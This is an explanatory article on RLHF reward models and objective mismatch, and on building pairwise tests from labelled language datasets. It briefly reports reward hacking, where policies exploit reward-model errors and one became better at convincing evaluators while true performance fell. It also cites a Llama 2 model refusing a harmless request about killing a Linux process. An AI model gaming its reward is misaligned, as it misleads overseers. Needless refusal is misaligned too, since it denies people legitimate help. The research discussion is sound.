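# Reward-model accuracy on standard language tasks and the problem of objective mismatch

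## What a reward model is and what objective mismatch means

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judges because reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, needs a judgement on every answer the language model tries, and people cannot judge answers that quickly. Developers instead collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the language model's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of a longer process. It follows supervised training on example answers, and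 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, now complements it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

An objective is the quantity that a training stage is designed to raise or lower. RLHF has several stages, each with its own objective, and progress on one does not necessarily lead to progress on the next or on what the developer wanted. When it doesn't, researchers call the problem objective mismatch.

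### One film review through the pipeline

Suppose a developer wants a language model to read film reviews, briefly explain how each reviewer felt, and then label the review positive or negative. One invented review reads, "The plot drags for an hour, but the two leads are so good that I forgave it everything." The reviewer gave the film four stars out of five, so the dataset records the review as positive, and this recorded answer is called the gold label.

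The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a collection of reviews, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. Afterwards it answers in the right form, but the approach has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes them. Written demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

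Next, the developer samples answers from the fine-tuned model. For the review above, answer A explains that the acting outweighs the slow plot and ends with "positive". Answer B dwells on the dragging plot and ends with "negative". An annotator reads both and picks A. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran an early form of this pipeline at OpenAI. They asked people to choose among four answers because people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. The choices were still noisy. On sentiment and summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time.

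The comparisons then become training data for the reward model. Usually the developer takes a pretrained language model, removes the last layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in its place a layer that outputs a single number. (There are other designs. An implicit reward model gets its score from a language model's own log-probabilities, and a generative reward model writes out reasons before its verdict.)

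Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to many reviews. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score has a penalty attached. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy earns

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the review, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\rho$ the model from which training started, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Say that answer A has a score of 1.5 and that $\beta$ is 0.3. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write A, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69, and A is worth only 0.81. On average over the policy's answers, the penalty measures how far the policy has drifted, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler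 (KL) divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because their reward model was trained on answers from the starting model, so its scores were trustworthy only for similar text. They also needed it for one of their tasks, continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone. The labellers judged only tone, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### From a preference to a score

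The annotator only said that A was better than B. To turn that into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden quality, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.9, the difference is 0.6 and the implied probability that a person prefers A is about 65%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the annotator really made:

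$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

In this example, the loss is −ln 0.65, or about 0.44. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69. If the scores were reversed, with 0.9 for A and 1.5 for B, the loss would be 1.04. Training the reward model reduces the average loss over thousands of comparisons.

The formula does not fix the level of the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.9 would give the same 65% and the same loss, so Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A score of 1.5 on one review therefore may not mean the same as a score of 1.5 on another. To fix the scale, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their reward model's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's answers.

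Evaluators usually report pairwise accuracy rather than the loss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, so guessing would get about 50%. It ignores the margin between the two scores. Our pair counts as right with scores of 1.5 and 0.9, and it would also count as right with 0.91 and 0.90, or with 9 and 0.9.

A reward model can therefore have high accuracy and still have a high loss. For example, a model that gets nine pairs right by a margin of 0.1 each and one pair wrong by a margin of 3 has an accuracy of 90%, but its average loss is about 0.88. That is worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing and gives every answer the same score.

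The margin also affects the policy. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model writes each half the time, and $\beta$ is again 0.3, then the best policy writes A 88% of the time with a margin of 0.6 and 55% of the time with a margin of 0.06. Both reward models get the same accuracy score on this pair because both rank A above B.

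### Where the term comes from

The term "objective mismatch" is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) coined it for the situation in which someone optimises one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, measure will also improve. In model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of robotics and control, a system first learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions. The predictor, called a dynamics model, is trained to maximise the likelihood of the next observed state, but the controller that uses it is meant to maximise reward, for example by keeping a pole upright.

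The hope that better prediction would lead to better policies had a theoretical basis. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a theorem that limits how wrong a dynamics model can be about the reward a policy will earn. One part of this limit shrinks as the model's predictions improve, and the other grows as the policy moves away from the behaviour that produced the training data. Better prediction therefore helps if the policy stays close to that behaviour, but staying close limits how much the policy can improve. The KL penalty in RLHF involves a similar trade-off.

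Lambert and colleagues tested the assumption on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They gathered 1,000 dynamics models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a controller earned by using it. More accurate models tended to yield higher rewards when they measured accuracy on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when they used data covering the whole range of possible states. During training on the cart task, reward peaked at a very different point from where prediction error was lowest.

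In their most striking test, they took a dynamics model for the cart task that earned a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180. They searched for small changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less likely. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The accuracy measure therefore could not tell a good dynamics model from a bad one, though the test doesn't show how often such damage arises in ordinary training, because it used only one model and changes chosen to lower the reward.

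Control researchers have since worked on the problem. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers offering remedies, many of which train the dynamics model with its later use in mind. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the term "objective mismatch" to simulated people that robots practise on, and treats it as an open question whether the most lifelike simulated person is the most useful to learn from.

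### Three links in a language model's training

Lambert and Calandra, who had both worked on the 2020 paper, applied the idea to language models in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). In control, two parts had to be kept in line, the dynamics model and the policy. In RLHF there are three: the reward model, the policy, and the evaluations people use to judge the finished model. Errors in the reward model are also harder to notice. A simulated cart has a true reward, because the pole either stays up or falls, but there is no such reward for a good answer to a question.

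Each pair of parts forms a link, and at each link developers tend to assume something that they have not checked.

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so a rising reward doesn't always mean an improving policy. Common engineering practice assumes that it does, and teams with large models spend extra computing power looking for training runs in which the reward climbs steadily. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes what usually happens when researchers use a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The score being optimised keeps increasing, while the gold score improves at first and then gets worse.

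The link between reward model and evaluation rests on the assumption that a reward model which agrees with held-out human choices is a suitable target for optimisation. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra put the highest agreement that reward models usually reached in practice at 60 to 75%, and asked what accounts for the remaining disagreement. Some of it must come from disagreement between people, given how often members of Ziegler's team disagreed with each other. This keeps the maximum possible accuracy below 100%, but nobody had established that maximum for different kinds of preference data. The concern remains in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap", and notes that most benchmarks still test reward models in isolation.

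At the link from policy to evaluation, developers assume that a policy with a high reward will also do well on later tests. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to objective mismatch but is where the problem is easiest to see. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a case in which human evaluators rated a model's performance 9.4 points higher after RLHF, while a measure of its true performance fell by 1.8. The policy had become better at convincing people, which means an evaluation can share the reward model's blind spots and agree with it when it is wrong.

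*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments. It attributes common complaints about chatbots to objective mismatch. One example is a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. That explanation is plausible, but a refusal like this could equally come from a reward model that predicted human preferences poorly.

### Mismatch and plain error

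A reward model is trained on annotators' choices. If it predicts new choices by the same annotators badly, it is failing at its own objective, and more comparisons or a larger network may well fix that. Under objective mismatch, the model can predict those choices very well and still be poor at the judgement the developer cares about. More data of the same kind will then improve its predictions of the annotators' choices rather than that judgement.

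Return to the film reviews. Imagine that the annotators are in a hurry and mostly pick the answer with the better-written explanation. A reward model trained on their choices might match 75% of their further choices, near the top of the usual range. Now show it pairs in which both explanations are equally polished and only the label differs, and it might do hardly better than a coin. A second reward model, with far too few comparisons to train on, might manage 55% on both tests. On the label test the two would look alike, though they have quite different faults. (These figures are made up for the illustration.)

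Something similar happened in the 2019 experiments, where Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned the labellers' judgments, including their use of this shortcut. The researchers also warn that a good rating from the labellers who supplied the training data shows only that the model fits those labellers' preferences.

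Its sentiment task provides similar evidence. The team trained one policy using a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews as the reward, and another using a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons of story continuations. People preferred the second policy 77% of the time. The classifier could recognise a positive product review, but that was not quite the skill the task needed. The labellers who judged the policies came from the same service as those who supplied the comparisons, so the 77% probably overstates the second policy's advantage somewhat.

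In practice the two faults overlap, and Liu and colleagues explain why. The true worth of an answer is the reward model's score plus an error. This error can be small on average over the training comparisons but large for particular answers, and a policy optimised for high scores will move towards the answers that the reward model overrates. Many of these will be of a kind that was rare in the training data. Ordinary error on such answers becomes a mismatch once optimisation leads the policy to produce them, and held-out accuracy does not reveal this because it is measured on pairs like those in the training data.

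A single accuracy figure therefore cannot separate the two faults. Measuring accuracy on several tasks might do better, because the training objective stays the same while the judgement being tested changes. Liao and colleagues at Tencent did this in 2024, with tasks ranging from classifying sentiment to rating how similar two sentences are. Suppose one reward model, trained once on one kind of preference, picks the better answer nearly every time on the sentiment task and about half the time on the similarity task. Its training objective may never have rewarded the judgement needed to rate similarity. But the similarity task might also just be harder, have less reliable gold labels, or use test pairs whose answers are closer in quality. The gap in accuracy alone would not show that the training objective is at fault.

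## Turning labelled language datasets into tests for a reward model

An evaluator has to know where the test pairs came from to interpret a gap in accuracy between two tasks. Public datasets for language understanding are a convenient starting point because every example already has a gold label, but they don't contain pairs of answers for a reward model to compare. The evaluator has to make those pairs. Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for eight datasets in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*.

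### From a labelled example to a pair of answers

The evaluator chooses the tasks and rewrites each example as a question in ordinary language. One of Liao's examples is an article from AGNews, a collection of news articles. The article, headlined "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black", reports that short-sellers, who bet on falling prices, are making money again. The question is which label fits the article best: world politics, sports, business, or science and technology. The gold label is business.

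Liao and colleagues then created two answers, each consisting of a rationale followed by its label. One answer used the correct label, "Business", and the other used a wrong label picked at random, in this case "World Politics". They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for each rationale separately, both times requesting a confident tone "regardless of the true answer". In an invented example, the rationale for "World Politics" might treat the mood on Wall Street as a judgment on the government.

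The two answers form a label-sensitive pair, meaning they answer the same question with different labels and the one with the gold label counts as better. Here that is the business answer. Nobody has to rank the two, because the dataset already includes the gold label.

In a rationale-sensitive pair, both answers have the same label and differ only in their explanations. Both might give the label "business", one because the article is about investors' profits and the other because Reuters published it. The dataset has no gold label for explanations, so someone has to judge which is better. The dataset also doesn't rank wrong labels, so an evaluator should leave out pairs whose answers have different wrong labels, such as sports and world politics.

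GPT-4 sometimes refused to justify a label, especially a wrong one, or wrote a rationale that did not match it. Liao and colleagues revised their prompts, checked samples by hand and trained a classifier to filter out bad responses. Without this cleaning, the reward model could identify a wrong answer from its half-hearted rationale. The filter may also remove some of the least defensible wrong labels, which would make the test slightly harder.

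Finally, the evaluator holds out some pairs for testing. Splitting the data by question is safer than splitting it by pair. If one pair about the Wall Street article is in training and another is in the test, a reward model can do well by memorizing the article. Liao and colleagues trained on about 12,300 label-sensitive pairs for most tasks but capped the labelled training data at 5,000 examples per task, which suggests that many pairs shared a question.

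### The eight datasets and their gold labels

Five of the eight datasets (SST-2, MRPC, QQP, MNLI and STS-B) come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark assembled from existing collections. In the table below, the AppReviews and QQP examples are invented, and the others come from the published datasets or their documentation.

| Dataset | Example question | Possible labels | Source of the gold label |
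|---|---|---|---|
| MR | How does the writer of "yet another weepy southern bore-athon" feel about the film? | negative, positive | The critic's own verdict |
| SST-2 | What sentiment does "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny" express? | negative, positive | Readers' ratings of the text |
| AppReviews | How favourable is "Crashes whenever I open a photo"? | 1 to 5 | The user's own star rating |
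| AGNews | Which label best describes the article about Wall Street? | four topics | The article's news category |
| MRPC | Does "Wynn paid" a sum for a Renoir mean the same as "Wynn nabbed" it for that sum? | no, yes | Two judges, with a third to settle disagreements |
| QQP | Are "How do I learn chess?" and "What is the best way to learn chess?" duplicates? | no, yes | Human labellers |
| MNLI | How does "I am a lacto-vegetarian" relate to "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy"? | entailment, neutral, contradiction | Majority of five annotators |
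| STS-B | How similar are "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game"? | 0 to 5 | Average of five annotators |

The labels in MR and SST-2 come from different sources, although the tasks look the same and draw on the same film reviews. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, collected 10,662 short extracts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and gave each one the site's label for the whole review. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, later had three readers rate the sentiment of each phrase in the extracts with a slider.

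The two methods can give opposite labels. One critic wrote that a film "feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine". The full review gave the film three stars out of five, so Rotten Tomatoes counted it as positive, and MR labels the extract positive too. Socher and colleagues point out that most people who read only the extract would disagree. A reward model that preferred "negative" here would be marked wrong on the MR pair, even though "negative" is the correct reading of the sentence. An evaluator who uses both datasets should also check for shared extracts, since a training example from one may be in the test set of the other.

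AppReviews has a similar problem. The user's stars reflect their experience with an app, but the written review may cover only part of that experience, so a reader may not be able to infer the rating from the text. Pang and Lee quote a film critic who admits that his reviews sometimes suggest a different grade from the one he gives, because the grade is meant to capture his overall impression.

In sentence-pair tasks, the labels depend on the instructions that annotators received. Dolan and Brockett built MRPC from news articles, as they describe in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (2005). They set their selection software to include many "near-miss" pairs, which overlap in wording but differ in meaning. Judges then decided whether the sentences meant the same thing "at a high level", so a paraphrase could omit some details. When Dolan and Brockett tried to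 make the criteria more concrete, the judges agreed with each other less.

In one of Liao's MRPC examples, two sentences describe mourners chanting "Celia, Celia" on the way to a funeral home, but only one adds that they sang pieces of her songs. The gold label is "no", meaning the sentences are not paraphrases, and GPT-4's rationale cites the missing singing. One could just as reasonably justify "yes" by treating the singing as a minor detail.

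To build MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave crowdworkers a premise sentence and asked them to write one sentence that must be true if the premise is true (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). Four other workers then labelled each pair in the test and development sets, and the majority label among these four and the writer's own became the gold label. In the cheese example, the gold label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

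STS-B asks for a number. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, describe its scale, which runs from 0 for completely dissimilar sentences to 5 for sentences with the same meaning. A score of 4 means that only unimportant details differ, and a 3 means that some important information differs or is missing. (The GLUE paper gives the scale as 1 to 5, a small discrepancy that matters if an evaluator copies it into the question.)

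### Making a wrong score

For a categorical task, any label other than the gold one is wrong. A graded task has no natural wrong answer, because 2.7 is hardly a mistake when the gold score is 2.8. Liao and colleagues therefore used a rule for STS-B and AppReviews. If $y$ is the gold score and $u$ is a random number between −1 and 1, the wrong score $w$ is

$$w = \begin{cases} y + 3 + u & \text{if this is at most } 5 \\ y + 3 + u - 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

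In the paper's example, the gold score is 2.8. Adding a random number gives 6.1, which is off the scale, so subtracting 5 brings it to 1.1. The reward model then has to prefer an answer ending in 2.8 to one ending in 1.1.

The amount added is always between 2 and 4. If the result stays on the scale, the wrong score is 2 to 4 points too high. If it exceeds 5, subtracting 5 leaves a score that is 1 to 3 points too low. Wrong scores on STS-B are therefore always at least 1 point away from the correct score. A reward model could pass the test even if it couldn't distinguish a 3.2 from a 3.8, although on this scale a 3 means that important details differ and a 4 means that only unimportant ones do.

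On AppReviews, the wrong score is rounded to a whole number of stars, so some pairs do have the smallest possible error of one star. But the rule can also produce a score of zero, although the question allows only one to five. For example, a three-star review with a random number of −0.8 gives 5.2, then 0.2, which rounds to zero. If the random numbers are spread evenly, this happens to a quarter of two-star and three-star reviews, unless a further step removes the zeros. A reward model could reject zero-star answers without reading the review.

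### How often people agree with the gold label

People disagree about labels in these datasets too, which lowers the accuracy to expect. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on the GLUE tasks. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then collected five labels for each of 500 test examples and compared the majority vote with the gold label. They also looked separately at the examples on which all five workers agreed. For comparison, the last column of the table shows results for BERT, a 2018 language model trained on each task's full training set.

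| Dataset | Majority of five workers | When all five agreed | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 92.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% |
| MRPC | 80.8% | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| QQP | 80.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| STS-B (correlation × 100) | 92.7 | 98.9 | 87.6 |

(The MNLI figures are for the kinds of text that also appear in its training set. For STS-B, the workers' scores were averaged.)

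People match the labels in SST-2 almost perfectly, but those in the two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP, much less well. BERT beat the workers on both, so the human score isn't a strict upper limit. A model trained on QQP's 364,000 examples can learn labelling habits that nobody wrote down. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing short instructions that matched the QQP labels. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored below the workers on both datasets, with 78.5% on MRPC and 77.8% on QQP.

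The MRPC labels also suggest that people disagree about what counts as a paraphrase rather than making random slips. The original judges agreed with each other 84% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge would have been right about 91% of the time, and the majority vote of five equally good new judges would match the gold label about 97% of the time. The majority vote of Nangia and Bowman's workers matched it 80.8% of the time. Some of these workers were surely less careful than the original judges, but majority voting should remove most individual slips.

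Single annotators sometimes disagree with the majority's gold label. In MNLI, Williams and colleagues found that individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, and that all five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of examples. The 88.7% is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the gold label.

An evaluator needs to convert these figures before comparing them with pairwise accuracy. On a task with two labels, choosing between the two answers is the same as choosing a label, so 80% agreement on QQP corresponds to about 80% of pairs judged correctly, if the rationales don't sway anyone. Pairs are easier when the task has three or four labels. Someone who mislabels 8% of MNLI examples would get roughly 96% of pairs right, because the randomly chosen wrong label would be the one they would have chosen only about half the time. The STS-B figure is a correlation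 and can't be converted this way.

Wrong gold labels also shrink the differences between reward models. If a share $e$ of the labels in a two-label task are wrong, and a reward model's mistakes are unrelated to them, a model with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, reward models that are truly 95% and 85% accurate will score 86% and 78%, so the measured gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

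All these levels are well above those for open-ended preference data, where annotators choose the chatbot answer or summary they like better. Lambert and Calandra's figure of 60 to 75% is for reward models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between human annotators limits accuracy to somewhere between 60 and 70% on two widely used preference datasets. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be excellent on such data but poor on SST-2.

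These human figures also have weaknesses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines in language benchmarks are unreliable, and notes that one baseline in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, is based on only 100 examples. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023) points out that STS-B's creators published no figures for agreement between its raters.

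### How many pairs a comparison needs

Even with perfect labels, a test on a limited number of pairs gives only an estimate of accuracy. If a reward model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Liao and colleagues don't report the number of held-out pairs, but their percentages for STS-B are consistent with 547. With that many pairs, the standard error at 50% accuracy is √(0.25/547), or about 2.1 percentage points. A reward model that picked at random would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of such tests, so a score of 53% would not be evidence that a model does better than chance.

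The same method gives 271 pairs for AGNews, 313 for MRPC, 451 for SST-2, 618 for MR, 778 for QQP, 801 for AppReviews and 1,341 for MNLI. At 50% accuracy, the standard error ranges from 1.4 points on MNLI to 3.0 on AGNews. It shrinks as accuracy rises, falling to 1.8 on AGNews at 90%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many pairs.

To calculate the standard error of the gap in accuracy between two tasks, the evaluator squares the two tasks' standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. With accuracy of 50% on STS-B and 90% on AGNews, this is about 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points but not one of 40.

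Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than testing them on separate sets, because both get the same mix of easy and hard questions. The difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs where one model is right and the other is wrong. If model A alone is right on 40 of the 547 pairs and model B alone is right on 20, A leads by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the models instead scored 80% and 76.3% on two separate sets of 547 pairs, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the same lead could well be due to chance.

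The formula assumes that pairs are independent. Ten pairs about one article carry less information than ten pairs about ten articles, so an evaluator with several pairs per question should calculate the error across questions. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. A second reward model trained on the same data from a different random start may have a somewhat different true accuracy, and the only way to measure this variation is to repeat the training.

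### Which mistakes to include

The strongest reason to use large errors is that people agree about them. Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged which was more positive or whether they were equal. They were right every time when the ratings differed by at least one and a half stars. Their accuracy fell to 83% at one star and 69% at half a star. Guessing would give 33%. The half-star figure comes from only 67 pairs, so its standard error is nearly 6 points, but the overall pattern is clear.

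When the wrong answer in a test pair is close to the gold score, the gold label can be almost meaningless. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked 15 language researchers to rate STS-B sentences again. One item pairs someone grating a carrot with a woman grating "an orange food". Its gold score is 2.5, but the new ratings ran from 0.5 to 4.5. If the wrong answer were 1.0, which Liao's rule could produce, 12 of the 15 ratings would be closer to the gold score. If it were 2.0, only seven would be. This is an extreme case, chosen to illustrate disagreement, and the same researchers rated other sentences almost unanimously.

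A test with only large errors may miss the mistakes that matter in training. The policies in Liao's study produced STS-B scores that correlated with the gold scores at about 0.9, so most of their errors were probably small, and a reward model has to rank those answers too. RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, includes pairs with large and small gaps in quality. Some of its easy pairs match chatbot answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1, while some hard ones match answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6. One reward model built on Llama 3 scored 99.4% on the main chat section and 65.1% on the hard one, which also contains answers written to mislead. With a graded task, an evaluator can easily build pairs at several distances and report accuracy for each distance next to the human figure.

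In categorical tasks too, some wrong labels are more plausible than others. For the Wall Street headline, "sports" is a more plausible mistake than "world politics" because the Bears are also a football team. Random selection doesn't account for this, so an evaluator could instead use the wrong label that people or models choose most often.

The choice of model to write the answers also matters. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4, which let them get an answer for any label they wanted and test every reward model on the same pairs. On-policy pairs, sampled from the policy in training, contain the mistakes that the reward model will have to catch, but few of them have different labels. On SST-2, only 5.4% of the pairs that Liao and colleagues sampled from their fine-tuned model did, compared with 24.6% on AppReviews. Collecting 500 label-sensitive pairs would therefore take about 9,300 sampled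 pairs on SST-2 and about 2,000 on AppReviews. These pairs would also come mostly from questions where that policy's choice of label was uncertain, so results for two policies would not be directly comparable. Using a fixed set to compare reward models and a smaller on-policy set for each training run would meet both needs.

The wording of the answers must not reveal which one is correct. Having GPT-4 write both answers helps. Some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs match a human reference answer with a faulty answer from a language model, so a reward model could do well by recognising human prose. Wang, Singh and colleagues checked part of GLUE for a related flaw. They trained simple classifiers to predict the relation between two sentences from the second sentence alone, and got 32.7% and 36.4% accuracy on their own test examples, close to the one-third expected from guessing. An evaluator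 can adapt this check by training a classifier on answers without their questions. If it picks the gold answer much more than half the time, the answers contain clues to which one is correct.

The labels themselves can hint at the correct answer. In MRPC, 68% of the gold labels are "yes", so a reward model that always prefers "yes" will get 68% of pairs right if the test keeps that balance. On QQP, one that always prefers "no" would get 63% right. Using equal numbers of pairs for each gold label lowers both figures to 50%. Numeric scores can also give away the answer. An average of five whole-number ratings can end only in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, so a wrong score of 1.13 would stand out.

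## Ways of training a reward model and what each one teaches

Most methods of training a reward model use the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. They differ in where the pairs of answers come from, how the model computes its score, or whether the data include how much better one answer is than another.

### Ranked answers and labelled answers

Liao and colleagues trained two reward models from each of five base models (Llama 2, ChatGLM3, Mistral, Baichuan2 and Bloom), all with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

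To train the ranking-based reward model, the study sampled five answers to each question from the fine-tuned language model and asked GPT-4 to rank them on six criteria: accuracy, coherence, logicality, factuality, relevance and completeness. GPT-4 had to give its reasons before the ranking and could declare ties. The prompt did not include the gold label, so GPT-4 relied on its own view of the right label. The rankings produced 119,975 pairs. The study calls this method RLHF, although no humans ranked the answers.

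In most of these pairs, both answers have the same label, so the reward model learns nothing about labels from them. Suppose that four of the five answers about the Wall Street article end in "business" and one in "world politics". Of the ten possible pairs, four differ in their label and six only in their explanation. If all five answers end in "business", all ten pairs differ only in their explanation. On AGNews, only 7.5% of the sampled pairs had different labels, so at least about four in five articles must have received the same label in all five answers. If the training pairs had the mix that Liao and colleagues report for seven of the eight tasks, only about 13,800 of some 104,000 pairs on those tasks had different labels.

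The label-trained reward model learned from 95,200 label-sensitive pairs, built like those in the test. The loss function is the same, but scoring the gold label higher is what lowers the loss here, and no training pair compares two explanations for the same label.

Across the five base models, the label-trained models averaged 90.4% accuracy on held-out label-sensitive pairs, compared with 79.2% for the ranking-trained models. The gap ranged from 8.7 points for Baichuan2 to 15.2 for ChatGLM3. However, the two training methods also differed in other ways.

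| | Ranking-trained | Label-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 119,975 | 95,200 |
| Writer of the answers | Fine-tuned language model | GPT-4 |
| Basis for choosing the better answer | GPT-4's ranking | Gold label |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | Up to 10 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Batch size | 64 to 128 | 64 to 128 |

Who wrote the answers matters because GPT-4 also wrote the test pairs, so the label-trained models, unlike the ranking-trained ones, had been trained on the same kind of text.

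The number of epochs could matter too. Over ten epochs, the ranking-trained model sees about 1.2 million pairs, counting repeats, against 95,200 for the label-trained models, and it may start to memorise them. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned an ordinary reward model and got 81.4% on validation pairs after one epoch and 80.9% after two at the same learning rate. That drop is tiny, and we can't infer much from it about ten epochs. Liao and colleagues found that their results changed little within the settings they searched, but they report no ranking-trained model with a single epoch. The gap of about 11 points therefore reflects the whole training recipe, and some unknown part of it may have nothing to do with rankings or labels.

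### Imitation, right-or-wrong pairs and ranked pairs

Researchers were already using pairs of correct and incorrect labels before the 2024 study. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared three training objectives, using language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict the better answer in each pair and never sees the worse one. It chooses between two answers by taking the one with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Binary discrimination trains a scoring model on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other incorrect, while ranked preference modelling uses pairs in which one answer is merely better than the other. Askell and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss for both, so any difference between these two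 methods came from the data.

Six of the datasets were binary: Python functions that pass or fail their tests, a word-prediction task called Lambada, and four collections of ethical judgements. Three were ranked: pairs of summaries that people had compared, scenarios ordered by how pleasant they would be, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an event.

For their code comparison, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests, had language models write new versions of each, and ran the tests. They trained one model to imitate the versions that passed and another to score passing versions above failing ones. When each model ranked 100 new attempts at each test function, the two were about equally good at putting a working version first. Results on the other binary datasets were similar. On summaries, with 64,000 pairs for training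 and 29,000 for testing, the scoring model was far more accurate than the imitation model. It was also clearly better on the other two ranked datasets, and its advantage often grew with model size.

When answers are simply right or wrong, a model can learn most of what it needs from the right ones. Summaries aren't right or wrong in that way, and the better summary in a pair may still be poor. A model trained to imitate the better summaries copies the poor ones too. Developers can avoid this by keeping only the best examples, but that leaves much less data. A reward model can use all the pairs because it only has to learn which summary in each pair is better.

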